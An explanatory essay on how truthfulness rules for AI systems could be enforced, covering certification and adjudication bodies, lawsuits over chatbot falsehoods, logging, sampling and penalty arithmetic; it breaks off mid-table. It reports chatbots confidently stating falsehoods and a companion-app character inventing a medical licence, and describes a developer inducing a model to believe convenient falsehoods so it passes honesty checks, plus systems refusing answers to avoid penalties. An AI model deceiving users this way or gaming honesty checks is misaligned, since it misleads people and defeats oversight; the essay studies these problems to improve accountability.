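# Judging and certifying whether AI systems tell the truth: how false statements could be detected and truthful systems recognised

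## Why a truthfulness rule needs bodies to check it

Chatbots, company assistants and other AI systems that converse in ordinary language sometimes state falsehoods, and people act on them. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) mentions a survey in which two in five Americans had already used AI tools to look for election information, although only 40% trusted the tools on when, where and how to vote. One possible response is a truthfulness rule, which could be a law, an industry standard or a condition of sale, requiring that AI systems never state falsehoods, or do so only rarely. Such a rule is easy to write, but enforcing it raises two information problems.

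An enforcer can punish only the violations that someone detects. Most conversations with a chatbot are private, and users often ask because they do not know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice a false one. A developer can also spend heavily on making its system truthful and gain nothing, because buyers cannot tell that system from an untruthful one and so will not pay more for it. Sellers of sound second-hand cars have the same problem when buyers cannot inspect the engine.

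### The 2021 proposal

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that a truthfulness standard is enforceable only if enforcers can detect violations or the developers bound by it can credibly show that they comply. It proposes two kinds of specialised institution that could help with both. Adjudication bodies would judge AI statements that someone has challenged. Certification bodies would assess a whole system, usually before release, and vouch that it meets the standard. The paper leaves open whether these would be new organisations, existing standards bodies, departments of platform companies or decentralised groups modelled on Wikipedia.

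The paper briefly mentions a medical insurer's AI system that falsely tells a customer that their policy does not cover an expensive but effective treatment. With some added detail, the case shows all five roles in the proposal. A software company, the developer, builds the assistant. Before release, a certifier examines and questions the system, then decides whether to vouch for it. The insurer, as the deployer (the paper's word is "principal"), then connects the assistant to its policy documents and sets its task. A patient, the user, asks whether the policy covers an operation, and the assistant says no. If the patient or their doctor disputes the answer, an adjudicator compares the record of the conversation with the policy and decides whether the statement broke the standard.

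Without a certifier and an adjudicator, the mistake may be discovered only by luck. The patient may pay for the operation or go without it, and the insurer has little reason to check because it has saved money. Evans and colleagues note that in practice some roles may be missing and one organisation may fill several, as when an insurer builds its own assistant.

The patient would have some recourse under existing law, at least after finding out. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, discusses the defence the insurer would probably raise, that its chatbot had no authority to change the terms. That defence may settle whether the contract changed, but not whether the customer reasonably relied on an answer given through a channel the company chose, whether the answer interfered with a legal right, or whether the company must now find out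 which other customers received the same wrong answer. All these questions depend on one customer's circumstances and on what followed from the answer, whereas Evans and colleagues wanted a rule about the statement itself.

### Why truth, and not honesty or harm

In their terms a truthful system is one that rarely states falsehoods, whatever it may "believe". An honest system asserts only what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. They write the strict versions as implications that hold for every statement S, together with a property that links the two:

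- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness. If the insurer's assistant mistakes last year's policy in its files for the current one, its denial of cover is honest but false. A system that never states anything is trivially truthful and honest under these definitions, so any standard has to be paired with a requirement to give useful answers.

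The ordinary idea of a lie concerns honesty, and the reasons for aiming a rule at truthfulness instead are mostly practical. An evaluator can check the assistant's truthfulness by reading the policy, but to check its honesty the evaluator must establish what the system believes, and it is not clear that present systems have beliefs in any useful sense. A developer who wanted a system free to lie could also deliberately make its workings hard to interpret. Evans and colleagues add that a large system may consist of many parts with no clear boundary between them. They compare it to a company, which has arguably lied if its spokeswoman sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false.

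Their most distinctive argument is that if training rewards a system for honesty and also, perhaps by accident, for some convenient falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. An insurer's assistant trained this way might sincerely believe that policies cover less than they do, and it would pass every honesty check. A developer could even cause such a delusion on purpose, then deploy the system where the false belief misleads users most and costs the company least.

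Honesty is still useful evidence. Evans and colleagues would let certifiers test for it as a supplement to testing for truthfulness, because a system that is usually truthful and always says what it believes is less likely to use its rare falsehoods to do damage. Judging truthfulness also requires somebody to know what is true, or at least what is probable, which judging honesty does not.

The other alternative is to penalise only falsehoods that do proven harm. Much existing law works roughly this way. Rules against fraud or defamation often require an intention to deceive, actual harm, or both. Intention is hard to apply to AI systems, for the same reason that belief is. Harm is much harder to establish than falsehood. In the insurer's case, an adjudicator could check the answer by reading the policy, but to prove harm they would have to follow the patient's health for months and then separate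 the effect of the wrong answer from everything else that happened. A harm rule would also miss the patient who never learned of the deception.

Evans and colleagues want sanctions to rise steeply with the severity of a falsehood, by which they mean how obviously far from the truth it is. A small error about a dose could therefore draw a lighter sanction than a gross error about a film, even when it does more damage. They would allow standards to differ between fields, with a stricter one for medical assistants, which would correct part of this mismatch. The rule also permits misleading true statements and almost never obliges a system to volunteer information. An assistant would comply if it accurately recited the exclusions in a policy but left out the exception under which the patient qualified. Evans and colleagues accept this gap because a vaguer rule would leave developers unsure what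 it required, and they hope that users can close some of it by asking further questions.

### From falsehood to negligent falsehood

A flat ban on false statements would still be unworkable, and the authors amend it twice.

The first amendment is needed because the people who check statements don't always know which ones are false. The standard therefore has to apply to statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, which the paper calls suspected falsehoods. What counts as unacceptably likely depends on the field, the period and how the system worded the statement. A statement that is more likely true than false can still fail if the system expressed far more confidence than the evidence justified. If the wording of the policy makes it 60% likely that the treatment isn't covered, "Probably not covered, but ask for a ruling" would be acceptable, but a flat "not covered" might not be.

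Evaluators can use information that has come to light since the conversation, while the system had only what was available at the time. If the hospital had sent the insurer the wrong name for the operation, the assistant's denial may have been a reasonable reply to the question it received. Evans and colleagues therefore penalise only *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. This judgement considers the information the system could reach, the ability of AI systems of its time to understand the subject, and the field's standards of evidence, but not why the system made the statement. The comparison is with AI systems of the period rather than the particular product, because otherwise a developer could escape penalties by releasing a weak system. How to make that comparison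 is a separate problem. The standard becomes stricter as the technology improves.

The definition helps determine who is responsible for the patient's wrong information. If the assistant misread a clear and current document, the developer is at fault. If the insurer loaded an outdated policy, or instructed the assistant to discourage claims, the insurer is at fault. If the bad information came from a third party that everyone had good reason to trust, probably no one was negligent, and Evans and colleagues would impose no sanction.

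### What each body needs, and what each misses

The authors set out the demands of certification and adjudication side by side, in substance as follows.

| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Full access to the system before release | A record of the system's statements and their context |
| Technical ability | A way to assess how truthful a whole system is | A way to judge statements for negligent falsehood in large numbers |
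| Surrounding conditions | Certified systems receive different treatment from uncertified ones | Many statements are open to judgement, and someone can punish violations |
| Institutional capacity | A guarantee that the released system is the one the certifier assessed | Means of gathering local evidence about a doubtful statement |
| Main risks | Certifiers who cannot evaluate new designs may hold them back; someone could abuse the process to require "brainwashed" systems | Poor judging may stifle original ideas; whoever captures the body could censor claim by claim |

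The row on surrounding conditions matters because the certifying and judging bodies both depend on others being willing to act on their findings. A certificate achieves nothing if buyers, app stores and regulators treat certified and uncertified systems alike, and a judgement achieves little if no penalty can follow.

Evans and colleagues think a standard could rest on either certification or adjudication, but they see an advantage in combining them because each can miss falsehoods. A certifier works with test questions, and real customers ask other things. It cannot have seen a particular patient's policy, and a system might behave well in tests but differently in use. An adjudicator avoids these problems by judging real conversations and consulting the policy itself. But it normally sees only answers that someone has challenged, and by then the harm may already have occurred. Certification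 can catch a tendency to false denials that no patient would have reported, while adjudication can expose failures that the tests did not provoke, and so give grounds for withdrawing a certificate. Both would miss a falsehood that no certifier thought to test for and no user thought to doubt.

For this reason, the paper suggests a possible complement modelled on consumer protection groups. Organisations could question released systems, try to get them to state falsehoods, and publish what they find. These testers could also bring cases to an adjudicator, and they would make it riskier for a developer to certify one system and release another.

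### The position in late 2026

As of November 2026, no body appears to certify AI systems as generally truthful or to judge complaints about AI statements against a general standard of truthfulness. Several organisations do parts of this work.

Courts come closest to adjudication. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai discusses four recent cases, two from China and one each from Germany and the United States, about hallucinations, the industry's term for false output that a language model produces because it predicts probable words without verifying facts. Cai finds courts increasingly willing to hold AI providers responsible for managing that risk. But a court decides who is liable for the harm in a particular dispute, under whichever law the claimant has invoked.

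The closest thing to a certification service for truthfulness comes from the British Standards Institution (BSI), the United Kingdom's national standards body. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes announced on 14 October. In one, BSI tests finished applications built on language models, including chatbots, and can measure whether their answers are correct and factually consistent. Because BSI tests the application with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards, an insurer could submit the assistant its patients use. The insurer would receive an evaluation of results, strengths and weaknesses. The certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust belong to a separate scheme, which assesses how well a company manages the risks of an AI product. The third scheme, tied to the EU's AI Act, concerns biometric systems.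 BSI cites survey research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after validation by an outside organisation. This fits the idea that truthful developers have trouble proving themselves, though BSI sells such validation.

Independent testers have made more progress. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact plans to put the same questions to leading models every day and publish the full results. The benchmark rates answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, whereas the 2021 standard covers only falsehood. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish summary of the first results, Full Fact asked five chatbots 22 questions daily for ten weeks from mid-July. The chatbots were usually right and resisted familiar misinformation,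 but they were sometimes wrong with complete confidence. On 15 September, for example, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

Other groups tested chatbots on the American midterm elections, and their figures are hard to reconcile. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models, Infobae reports, but the news agency that carried the result did not give the number of questions or the scoring method. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers a study of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers. The figure rose to 10.9% when the nonprofit also counted misleading claims, so a broader definition of truthfulness can double a system's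 apparent failure rate. Differences in questions, models and scoring could explain the rest of the gap, but there is no way to tell without a published method from Forum AI.

Developers dispute such findings too. Anthropic told NPR that the nonprofit had run part of its study through a programming interface, where some safeguards on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that an internal comparison with the ordinary web version had given similar results.

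## How false statements come to light and are challenged

Before anyone can rule on a false AI statement, someone has to notice that it is false and have a record of it. They must then trace it to a particular system and deployer, report it, and find a court or other body willing to hear the complaint. This process can fail at any step, and probably most false statements are never recognised as false.

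### Who notices

A chatbot's false statements can be harder to catch than a newspaper's. Thousands of people read a newspaper's claim, and some of them will know if it is false, but a chatbot can tell each user a different falsehood that no one else sees.

Users tend to discover a falsehood when it conflicts with something that happens later. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, although the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt found out when Air Canada rejected his claim. If the chatbot had instead denied that a reduced fare existed, he would have paid full price and probably never learned of the mistake. An insurer's false denial of cover could stay hidden in the same way.

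When a falsehood concerns a third person, the one who could recognise it isn't in the conversation. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices and that it had settled. No government had ever sued it. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned of a problem when a First Nation community near Halifax cancelled his concert. The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) describes his claim that an AI-generated summary had falsely listed convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child over the internet. Both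 found out only because someone who had believed the falsehood told them why they had cancelled.

The cases that reach court are a skewed sample of the false statements AI systems make. They mostly concern named people and companies, or promises that a company later refused to keep. A wrong answer about a drug interaction or a tax deadline may do more damage, but it names nobody, and the person it misled may never connect the damage with the answer. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over two years, but that count does not measure how often AI systems state falsehoods.

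### What a usable record contains

An adjudicator assessing a false statement needs to see the earlier conversation, which may change the statement's meaning, and any warnings shown to the user, which may affect how far the user could rely on it. To judge negligence, the adjudicator must also know which documents the system could access. To divide responsibility between developer and deployer, they need the model version and the deployer's instructions, which the user normally doesn't see.

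Asking a chatbot the same question again is a poor substitute for a record of its original answer, because chatbots usually generate text with some randomness and developers replace models often. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements by Bard, which Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes as a predecessor of the current Gemini model. Asking Gemini the same questions today would prove little about what Bard told people in 2023.

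Most claimants rely on screenshots. Moffatt had one, which was enough because Air Canada did not dispute it. But a screenshot may leave out the earlier questions, and anyone with a web browser can edit the text on a page before capturing it.

Digital signatures could make such evidence much harder to forge or deny. When an assistant answers, the company's server would bundle the conversation with the time, the model version and the deployer's name. It would compute a hash of the bundle, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The server would then sign the hash with a secret key and give the user the signed file. An adjudicator could recompute the hash and check the signature against the company's published key. Unless someone has stolen the secret key, a match proves that the company's server issued those words in that context. The signed file doesn't show whether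 the words are true, and it helps only if the user still has it when the falsehood comes to light, perhaps months later.

The alternative is for companies to keep full logs, which reduces users' privacy. People discuss illnesses, debts and marriages with chatbots, and false answers on these subjects can do great damage. Stored conversations can also reach people the user never had in mind, for purposes unrelated to the user. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That November she ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

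Insolvency creates a similar risk. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) covers the bankruptcy of the company behind an app on which people talk to invented characters. In December the company announced the sale of the app and business for $24.7 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that state attorneys general opposed the sale of user data, including children's chat records. The company replied that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

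A company could reduce the risk by keeping only the hashes and leaving the text with users. It could then confirm any conversation a user chose to produce, without being able to read or sell the rest. But this would rule out inspecting a random sample of conversations, because the company would not have the text. As a compromise, the company could keep the text encrypted for a fixed period and release it only after a complaint or when an auditor selects it at random.

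### From record to complaint

The claimant must next establish whose statement it was. Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. Google has also been unsuccessful so far in a similar dispute in Germany. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a temporary injunction from a Munich court. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. It therefore treated the summaries as Google's own statements, unlike ordinary search results.

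In the United States, the answer to the same question depends on Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. According to the blog, this protection shouldn't cover an AI company whose program creates a damaging accusation from text that contained none. It is harder to attribute a statement when a user helped write the character that makes it, as on Character.ai.

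Reporting then takes time and often costs money. Moffatt was pursuing about C$650, and many people would have given up. A user who complains to the company may get an apology, but the complaint normally stays in the company's files, where no one can count it alongside others. Courts also restrict who may complain. Only the person whose reputation has suffered can sue for defamation, so a customer who cancelled a good solar contract because of a false summary could not bring Wolf River's claim. The kind of adjudication body Evans and colleagues have in mind could also take complaints from relatives, competitors or professional chatbot testers, since their standard does not require an injured claimant.

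### Complaints, random samples and outside testers

Complaints come disproportionately from people who could detect the falsehood, and they are weak evidence of how often a system makes false statements. If one assistant receives ten complaints and another receives two, the first may simply have more users.

Random sampling of real conversations deals with both problems. If an auditor draws 10,000 conversations at random and finds 50 negligent falsehoods, the rate is about 0.5%, whether or not any user noticed them. The auditor needs access to private logs and must be able to work out the truth, which may mean obtaining a patient's policy. Software could check many more conversations than people can, but it would make errors of its own. Sampling is also likely to miss rare, disastrous falsehoods. A falsehood that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in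 a sample of 10,000.

Outside testers don't need the company's cooperation or access to anyone's private messages. They can choose questions whose answers they already know and look specifically for the worst failures. But their questions may differ from what the public asks, which would make the tests less realistic.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest such tests with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem,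 31% had serious problems with sourcing, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information.

The 45% figure is repeated most often, but the 20% figure comes closer to what a truthfulness standard would cover, because a missing attribution is a serious fault in journalism but not a false statement. Counting only false statements could even change how the assistants rank. In a press release, the EBU (2025) reported significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, more than double the rate of the others, but attributed this largely to poor sourcing. The journalists also did not ask whether an AI system of the time could have recognised each error. Giving outdated information, for example, might be negligent if the assistant could search the web but excusable if it could not.

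The study followed an earlier one by the BBC alone. In its full report, the EBU found some improvement since then but warned that results from many publishers are not directly comparable with the BBC's first set. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study by late 2026. Full Fact's daily benchmark is the closest thing to a successor, though it uses different questions and a different scoring scheme.

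Journalists can use the same approach to look for a single severe falsehood. White (2026), in *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, describes how the news organisation Spotlight PA used online articles and forums to find ten popular companion and role-playing apps. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one, then listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five of the apps (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. This shows that these apps allow the falsehood, but not how often ordinary users encounter it, because the reporter went looking for a doctor.

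### How the real cases went

Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation in February 2024, fifteen months after the conversation, at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. He had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the information was inaccurate, that the airline had been careless about it, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. An Air Canada employee had already admitted in an email that the chatbot had used misleading words. The chatbot's answer had also linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the lack of evidence that Air Canada had taken precautions, without investigating how the chatbot worked. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including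 interest and fees.

In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host in the American state of Georgia, had embezzled the group's money. Walters had no connection with the case. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023 and lost in May 2025.

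The court rejected the claim for several independent reasons. A reasonable reader would not have taken the accusation as fact, because ChatGPT had warned about errors and had said in the same conversation that it could not open the link Riehl supplied. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, because the company had worked to reduce such errors and had told users about them. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He had also suffered no damage. Everyone agreed on what ChatGPT had written and that it was untrue, but after two years Walters received nothing.

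Wolf River's case looks stronger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to specific losses. On 5 March 2025, a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had assured them that the accusations were false. The company told Google in a letter that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. But the case has moved slowly. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) gave Google 21 days to reply. In January 2026, ten months after the company sued, a federal judge was still deciding which court should hear the case. He sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. No later ruling appears to be public.

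In August 2024 a motorcycle dealer who disliked Starbuck's campaigning posted a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot falsely placed Starbuck at the attack on the US Capitol. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 and dropped the case after a settlement that August, under which Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. In October 2025 he sued Google over claims by Bard, including that he was a child rapist and had been convicted of assault. On 24 July 2026, Claims Journal reports, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. She ruled that it could go forward under ordinary defamation precedents but did not decide whether Google had defamed him.

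Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says he got this from the chatbot. In her decision, Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence, since the chatbot might be able to examine its own programming. This is a low standard, and the allegation seems unlikely to survive if the chatbot's statements are the only evidence. A language model generates a description of its own design the same way it generates any other text, so its account could be another hallucination. Google's internal records would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

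The Munich publishers got a result sooner. They went to court after Google failed to respond adequately to a cease-and-desist letter. The court registered the case in 2026 and had issued an injunction by early June. At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement by further research does not normally free its author from liability. German law doesn't require proof of fault for this type of injunction, which helps to explain the speed. The order stops Google from repeating the claims but does nothing for readers who already believed them. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). MacIsaac's suit will not settle these points, because he ended it in August 2026, some months after filing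 it in Ontario.

People in Europe can also challenge false statements about themselves under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the country's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it had falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons, and it mixed this claim with true details about his home town and family.

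Saved conversations were enough to show the inaccuracy, and neither complainant had to show that OpenAI was careless or that anyone had acted on the falsehood. An authority can order a correction and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision. By the time of the Norwegian complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, though noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

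In February 2026, a task force in Pennsylvania's Department of State began searching for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. The department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May against Character.ai's owner, Character Technologies, describes one investigator's test. He opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry", and chose a character called Emilie, described as a doctor of psychiatry. He told her that he felt sad, empty and tired. She mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and said that considering medication was within her remit as a doctor. When he asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

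The investigator noticed the falsehood because he knew what to check, and he documented it himself. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets the state seek an injunction without showing that anyone has been injured. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* summarises a serious reply from Character Technologies, which argues that its characters are fictional, that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, and that a user who knows this cannot reasonably rely on what a character claims.

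The suit was still pending in August, when *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026) discussed it. The bankruptcy has since complicated matters, because an injunction against Character Technologies would achieve much less if another company ran the app. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that attorneys general asked the bankruptcy judge on 3 December to postpone the sale hearing by seven days.

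### How these tests differ from negligent falsehood

| Test | What is wrong with the statement | Fault | Harm | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation (Moffatt) | Untrue or misleading | Lack of reasonable care | Loss through reasonable reliance | The person who relied on it |
| US defamation, private claimant (Wolf River) | False and damaging to reputation | At least negligence | Usually actual loss; sometimes presumed | The person or company defamed |
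| US defamation, public figure (Walters, Starbuck) | False and damaging to reputation | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Usually actual loss; sometimes presumed | The person defamed |
| GDPR accuracy (noyb) | Inaccurate personal data | None, for a correction | None, for a correction | The person described, or a group acting for them |
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | Offers medical practice without a licence | None, for an injunction | None | The state |
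| Negligent falsehood | Unacceptably likely to be false | An AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this | None | Anyone the adjudicator allows |

Negligent misrepresentation, which sounds like the closest legal match, defines negligence differently from Evans and colleagues. A court considers whether the company took reasonable care, whereas Evans and colleagues ask whether AI systems of the period could have recognised the statement as false. Under their standard, a company's precautions would be no defence if a comparable system would have caught the falsehood.

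In the Walters case, OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors counted in its favour. But ChatGPT wrote that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, then summarised the lawsuit anyway. An adjudicator could reasonably conclude that a system of that time could recognise that it had not read the lawsuit, and so find a negligent falsehood on the same facts. OpenAI's warnings would not necessarily have protected it either, because a general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help the user identify which sentences are wrong.

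In other cases the 2021 standard would be more lenient than existing law. If every source on the web gave the same wrong date of birth, no AI system could have identified the error and no one would face a sanction under the standard, but the GDPR would still entitle the person to a correction. The Medical Practice Act is also wider, because it forbids unlicensed practice even when every statement made is true. An adjudicator would also have to address Character Technologies' argument about fiction as directly as the court does. A line in a story that both sides understand as a story isn't an assertion, but a licence number given in answer to a sincere question about credentials looks much more like one.

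Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, looked for a general duty of this kind in European human rights law and the EU's rules on AI, product liability and online platforms. The duties they found bind certain professions, industries and public institutions, and rarely reach the private companies that provide general-purpose language models. A doctor or a public statistics office may have a duty to be accurate on a subject where a chatbot's provider has none. The researchers worry most about "careless speech", plausible and confident answers that contain errors or omit important context. One such answer may not do anyone enough harm to support a lawsuit, but millions of them gradually damage science, education and public debate. They propose a new legal duty for providers to build models that tell the truth.

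This fits the cases above, where a false statement mattered only as one element of a rule about consumers, reputation, personal data or medicine. These rules are unlikely to apply if a chatbot invents a battle in the Hundred Years' War.

Most new legislation also applies only to particular sectors. Mondaq describes a bill on AI in licensed professions that passed the New York Senate in May 2026 and went to the Assembly. It would stop operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, which would weaken a defence like Character Technologies'. Violations could cost up to $15,000 a day. But an amendment removed individuals' right to sue, so enforcement would depend on what the attorney general detects.

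### When a penalty deters

A company that weighs only money will avoid a falsehood if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain

The gain may be a sale or a denied claim. A company that is merely careless gains the money it saves by not making the system more accurate.

Suppose that users notice 10% of a system's falsehoods, report 5% of those they notice, and see 80% of their complaints upheld. The chance that any one falsehood leads to a penalty is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.004, or 0.4%. If the company gains $10 from each falsehood, the penalty must exceed $10 ÷ 0.004 = $2,500 to outweigh the gain on average. These rates are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones, but if the real rates are also small, the penalty must still be many times the gain.

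Ordinary compensation falls far short of what is needed to deter false statements. Air Canada paid C$812.02 over a fare difference of C$650.88. A company that deliberately weighed such sums would be deterred only if about 80% of similar falsehoods led to an award like this one. Publicity surely harmed the airline more than the award did, but few cases attract any.

Because the three rates multiply, raising any one of them lowers the necessary penalty in proportion. If a simple reporting button raised the share of noticed falsehoods that users report from 5% to 25%, the penalty would fall from $2,500 to $500. But if the company made its falsehoods more convincing, so that users noticed only 2% of them, the penalty would have to rise to $12,500. Enforcement that relies on complaints therefore gives an unscrupulous company a reason to deceive more skilfully.

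Random sampling removes most of that advantage because it doesn't depend on the user's suspicions. Suppose the same system holds a million conversations a month and 5,000 of them contain a $10 falsehood, for a total gain of $50,000. Complaints lead to about 20 penalties. An auditor also examines a random 1% of conversations, recognises 70% of the falsehoods in them, and has 80% of those findings upheld. The sample contains about 50 falsehoods, and 28 of them result in penalties. With roughly 48 penalties in all, each must exceed about $1,045 for the total to outweigh the gain. If the auditor samples 10% of conversations instead, sampling alone produces 280 penalties and the required penalty falls below $180.

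Sampling also lets a regulator fine a company for falsehoods that nobody has individually found. From 28 upheld findings in 10,000 conversations, the auditor can estimate that a full review of the million would have produced about 2,800, with a 95% range of roughly 1,900 to 4,000 from chance alone. The regulator could base the fine on that estimate. Since a full review would still miss or fail to uphold 44% of the falsehoods, the charge per estimated finding would have to exceed about $18, compared with $2,500 for each upheld complaint. Smaller charges based on a reliable estimate are also fairer to a company that loses one complaint by mistake. When a single wrong ruling costs thousands of dollars, a cautious developer may make its system refuse to answer.

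New York has proposed a maximum penalty of $15,000 a day. If a company made $10 from each of 1,000 falsehoods its AI system told a day, it would gain $10,000 daily, and the state would have to prove a violation on more than two days in three to make the falsehoods unprofitable. Investigators who test regularly should be able to prove one violation a day at that volume. At 2,000 falsehoods a day, though, the company would gain $20,000 and still profit even if investigators caught it every day.

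A penalty does not deter a company that cannot pay it, however it is calculated. CNA reports that Character.ai was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, and a company in that position may care little about another large claim. Regulators could require insurance or a deposit before a company releases an AI system, so that money is available to pay any penalty.

Sampling is vulnerable to tampering because the company usually holds the logs and could delete awkward conversations before the auditor draws the sample. The auditor could check for this if users kept signed copies of their conversations. If users volunteer 500 signed conversations and ten are missing from the company's log, the auditor knows that the log is incomplete.

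## Deciding whether a statement was negligently false

When a complaint or an audit identifies a doubtful statement, an adjudicator has to decide what it meant, how likely it was to be false, and whether an AI system of the time could have recognised that likelihood. Evans and colleagues suggest a procedure for each judgement, and a simple formula can combine the three.

The adjudicator first splits the statement into claims and lists the possible readings of each one. Every reading gets a weight, the probability that a listener would take the claim that way, so the weights add up to 1. Evaluators then give each reading an accuracy score between 0 and 1, using all the evidence now known. For a clear claim, this score is the probability that it is true. Comparison systems, whose judgement shows what it was feasible to recognise, score the same readings using only the information available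 at the time. In both cases the adjudicator multiplies each accuracy score by the weight of its reading and adds up the results:

score = (weight of reading 1 × its accuracy) + (weight of reading 2 × its accuracy) + …

If the evaluators' score and the comparison systems' score both fall below a set threshold, the claim is a negligent falsehood. If only the evaluators' score falls below it, the claim is probably false, but not negligently so.

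### A worked example

Evans and colleagues imagine an AI system that sells hats. It claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet (UV) light, but they block only UVB, the part that causes most sunburn. Most of the UV light that reaches the ground is UVA, which also damages skin.

In an example with invented numbers, 80% of shoppers take the claim to cover all ultraviolet light, and 20% take it to cover only the rays that burn. Evaluators give the broad reading a score of 0.05 because it is almost certainly false, and the narrow reading 0.95 because it is almost certainly true. The claim's score is (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.95) = 0.23, well below a threshold of 0.4. Whether the system was negligent depends on what information it had.

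| Who scores the claim | Broad reading (weight 0.8) | Narrow reading (weight 0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
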